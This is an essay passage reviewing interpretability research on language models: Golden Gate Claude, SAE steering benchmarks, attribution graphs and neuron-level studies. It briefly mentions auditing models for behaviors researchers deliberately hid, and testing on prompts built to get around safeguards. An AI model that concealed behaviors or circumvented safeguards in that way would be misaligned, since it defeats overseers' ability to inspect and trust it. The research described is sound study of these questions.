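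Anthropic let the public try a version for 24 hours. Its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives some typical replies. When asked how to spend $10, the chatbot recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When Willison (2024), in *Golden Gate Claude*, asked it to name a pet pelican, its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

DeepDream also raised activations far above their usual level, but it did so by changing the photograph, so every activation came from an input that someone could show to the network. Clamping sets the activation directly, and there may be no text that would produce it. However, clamping shows how a direction affects the output, while a DeepDream image shows only what activates a layer and not how that layer affects the label.

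### What clamping shows

The experiment shows that the direction can affect the model's replies. It also supports the label, because the researchers based it only on texts that activate the direction, then used it to predict what would happen in conversations where the direction is normally inactive. The replies could easily have been about a different subject or had no clear subject.

Clamping a direction to a high value can make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every reply, but this doesn't show that the direction normally makes the model talk about the bridge. Suppose the direction's activation, *z*, never goes above 5 on ordinary text, and a later unit that promotes talk of the bridge computes max(0, *z* − 20). On ordinary text the unit stays at 0, so the direction has no effect through it. Clamping *z* to 50 raises the unit to 30, and every reply mentions the bridge. To test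 the direction's normal role, researchers would have to switch it off while the model answers questions about San Francisco and see whether the answers get worse.

A less famous experiment in the same paper comes closer to this. Templeton's team found a direction that responds to errors in code. It responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it also responded to other errors, such as dividing by zero. When they clamped it to a high value, the model produced an error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a negative value on code that contained a bug, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug. In this second test the direction was already active, so the result is better evidence of what it normally does. However, SAE strengths can't normally be negative, so this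 setting was also unnatural.

Templeton and colleagues picked the bridge direction and three others because they were straightforward to interpret, and they say that these four aren't representative. They also compared 100 randomly chosen directions with 100 randomly chosen neurons, and a language model could describe the directions significantly better on average. They acknowledge that their set of directions is incomplete and that they lack rigorous methods for checking whether it captures the model's computations. About 65% of the directions in the largest SAE never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

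Anthropic's announcement was more confident. It called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" and said that finding and altering such features made the company surer that it was beginning to understand how language models work. The edit was surgical in that it changed one direction, but its effects reached almost every topic of conversation. The Hard Fork podcast episode *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024) billed the experiment as "a major breakthrough" in understanding these models.

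The strangest replies, in which the model describes itself as a bridge, are not so unusual. *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B, an open model, up and then down, one at a time, while asking "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. One neuron produced "I am a smallpox virus." A language model sorted the replies and nobody checked the classifications, so the percentage is approximate. Still, a bizarre answer to that question after a strong push is weak evidence that anyone understands the unit. The bridge result is better evidence because the label predicted which bizarre answer would appear.

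### Prompts and simple probes

Anthropic stressed, correctly, that it had not simply told the model to pretend to be a bridge. But such a prompt is the obvious comparison for the method, since it would presumably produce similar replies. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, made this comparison for 500 concepts on two of Google's open Gemma models. A language model scored each steered reply from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the user's instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is 0 if any of them is 0, as when a fluent reply about bridges ignores the question.

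AxBench also tested detection, meaning how well each method distinguishes texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The figures below are averages over both models.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.615 | |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE direction, chosen by its existing label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
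| SAE direction, chosen with labeled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | | 0.914 |

The difference in means is a very simple method that takes the average activations on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. It beat SAEs on both tasks.

The detection results suggest that the labels caused much of the problem, since choosing a direction with labeled examples instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. However, this didn't improve steering, and counting words detected concepts almost as well without looking inside the model. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so a direction that reliably indicates a concept doesn't necessarily make the model talk about it.

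Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar trouble in 2025, in a study of detecting harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes detected them almost perfectly, even in kinds of data they had not been trained on. Probes restricted to about 20 SAE directions did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards.

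SAEs have since done better on AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For example, a direction got the label "baseball" if it was often active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely in others. With these labels, SAE steering scored close to LoRA but still below prompting.

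This shows that some SAE directions are much better for steering than the 2025 figures suggested. But the researchers also screened the directions for their likely effect on the output and kept only the 50 best matches between a direction and a tag. Their result shows what a good direction can do, whereas AxBench sampled from a large catalogue of labels. Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting is an unfair comparison, because companies train chatbots to follow instructions. That doesn't matter to someone who wants a chatbot to mention baseball, but the objection is right if the question is whether the model has a baseball direction, since a successful prompt shows nothing about what is inside the model.

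### Attribution graphs

Clamping one direction shows its total effect but not the steps in between. In 2025, Anthropic published attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the features that influence one another, and finally the answer, on a single prompt. The researchers build a graph roughly as follows:

1. They train a transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Instead of copying a layer's activations, it predicts the output of the model's MLP blocks (the parts that contain its neurons) as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.
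2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks. The result is called a replacement model.
3. For the chosen prompt, they add whatever the transcoder got wrong as separate error terms. They also freeze the attention pattern, which determines how tokens pass information to one another, at the values it had in the original model.
4. With these parts frozen, the influences between features simply add up. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 1 to it. The researchers remove the weak links and group similar features under one name.

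The error terms guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. If the transcoder missed something important, the graph will show it only as an arrow from an unexplained error.

The researchers therefore tested the graphs on the original model. One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" leading to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leading to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and put California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a better test than Golden Gate Claude because the graph implied a specific new answer, which a model that had only memorized a link from Dallas to Austin would probably not have given.

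The researchers wrote that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small part of what the model was doing. This admission is valuable because the early feature-visualization articles rarely reported a success rate.

Later work asked whether the graphs need a transcoder at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, built similar graphs from a model's own neurons. Their main test was grammatical agreement, for example whether Llama 3.1 8B continues "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" or "has". They chose the most influential neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. They then replaced the activations of all the remaining neurons with their averages and computed

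faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here *m* is the strength of the model's preference for the correct verb form when only the chosen neurons work normally, when none do, or when all do. If the preference is 3.8 with the chosen neurons, 0 with none and 4 with all, faithfulness is 0.95.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them eliminated almost all of the preference. SAE features did about equally well. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons measured the output of the whole MLP block, which already mixes the contributions of many neurons. Measuring each neuron's own activation instead gave circuits about 100 times smaller.

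Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas study in the neurons of a Llama model. They found small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. This supports Anthropic's account of the intermediate step, since a different method found it in a different model. It also removes one reason for preferring transcoders, which take a lot of compute to train and leave an error that nobody can interpret. Both cases are quite favorable, though, because the sentences follow a few fixed templates and "Texas" is an easy intermediate step to guess.

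### Goodfire's neurons

Nick Cammarata's essay about vision networks, discussed in the section on Microscope, also describes preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. From these, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, that 7% have two related jobs, and that researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4%. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in these models can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A neuron that is positive for Colorado and negative for legal terms has two jobs, but each of its poles has one. Counting poles instead of neurons may explain part of the difference from earlier studies, including Templeton's, that found neurons much harder to read.

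Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. They report three main results:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts, for every token, raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.
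- Most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest. The researchers worked this out from circuits, by looking at which earlier neurons excite a neuron and which later ones use it.
- AI agents ran experiments and wrote descriptions of neurons that predict when they are active.

The descriptions are the most direct answer to the old complaint about captions such as "dog detector", and the researchers tested them in several ways. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is fairly easy. If the description says "Colorado" but the neuron responds to all the mountain states, passages about Utah and Wyoming would expose the mistake, but random text hardly ever will. Borowski's participants also had an easy comparison, because they chose between photographs from opposite ends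 of a unit's range.

In another test, the agents used descriptions of neurons to write texts that excited those neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. This is activation maximization with words, and as with images, it can produce a strong response even when the description is too narrow. A paragraph full of Colorado towns might also strongly excite a neuron that responds to mountain states in general, just as an image full of dogs can strongly excite a unit that detects fur.

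The simulation test is harder to pass with a description that misses what the neuron contributes. The researchers switched off a neuron, used its description to guess its activation at each token, and put the guesses back into the model. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For instance, if removing the neuron does 0.10 of damage and the best possible repair recovers 0.08, the guesses recover about 0.058. The 73% figure covers only strong activations, but the model depends on these most.

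Tigges's team also included baselines made from random directions, an important control because *Feature Visualization* had found in 2017 that random combinations of units often look meaningful too. Tigges and colleagues conclude that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is a more modest claim than the title of Cammarata's essay.

### One job or several?

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, by two researchers at Anthropic, supports Goodfire's view with a different argument. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running total. It can therefore push the total only along one line, however varied the texts that activate it. The researchers read what a neuron adds using the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language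 Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words.

One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatic description of the texts that excite the neuron doesn't mention the name, so someone who read only that description would probably have called the neuron polysemantic.

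Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count neurons that add one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative, even though each would need two labels. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Individual neurons may therefore be interpretable even when no single neuron stores the fact.

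*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares neurons with simpler and trained alternatives, as AxBench did for SAEs. It reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, a respectable result for an approach that needs no training. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in models.

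Other researchers still find several meanings in one neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a neuron's activations into separate themes and refines the description of each. These descriptions predict activations significantly better than those produced in one attempt by earlier methods. This doesn't necessarily contradict Goodfire, whose own method also divides a neuron's behavior into modes. Passwords and Gospels are separate themes among the inputs that activate the neuron, even though what it adds does the same job in both cases. Anyone who quotes a percentage of "clean" neurons therefore has to specify whether they classified neurons by what activates them or by what they add.

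### A falling share and a rising number

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai tested 23 open models from several families, with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. For each model, the group measured how many neurons had to stay on for each token to keep the rise in prediction error within the same 2.9%.

In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In the Gemma 3 family, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. This fits Goodfire's claim that neurons are sparse. But the number needed is the share multiplied by the total, and the total grew 36-fold:

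- Smallest: 0.379 × 37,000 ≈ 14,000 neurons per token
- Largest: 0.215 × 1,330,000 ≈ 286,000 neurons per token

So the largest model used a smaller fraction of its neurons and still needed about twenty times as many.

| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
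| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Which figure matters depends on the purpose. The falling share is encouraging for someone choosing a unit of analysis, because most neurons can be ignored at any given moment. The number matters more to someone who wants to explain everything behind one predicted word, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for each token. A narrower question needs far fewer neurons, such as the 200 for grammatical agreement. Part of the increase in number may come from the limit on added error. Larger models make smaller errors, so a 2.9% rise allows them less extra error in absolute terms.

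The group also examined Goodfire's own model. Tigges's team had left one expert untouched because it is always on. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than the headline 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and lowers the share to 12%, which is still quite sparse.

The router can also make neurons look more specialized than they are. If it sends all legal text to one expert, every neuron in that expert will seem to specialize in law, whatever the neuron itself does. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. The group had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model and warned that the result might differ, because that model's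 router depends much less on which token it receives.

### Old weaknesses in better experiments

The DeepDream post offered an untested guess about why its dumbbells had arms attached. In all three recent demonstrations, researchers changed something inside a model and measured the result. The CLIP researchers had done this for only a few units. Researchers have also become more open about limits. Anthropic gave a success rate for its graphs, and Cammarata warned against treating the 90% figure as precise.

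Demonstrations don't always include these warnings. The announcement of Golden Gate Claude leaves out the paper's statement that there was no rigorous way to check the features, and most people who chatted with the model probably never read the paper. Extreme values also remain popular, from setting a direction to ten times its maximum to using texts that activate a neuron more strongly than any recorded before.

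Choosing test material is perhaps the hardest problem to solve. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but asks which texts it used, since people hope that interpretability will warn them about behavior in unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing on gibberish, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes checking whether the explanation predicts the model's behavior better than just reading the prompt does. Anyone who reads a question asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas can predict "Austin" without a graph. The graph was useful because it also predicted "Sacramento" after the researchers changed the state.
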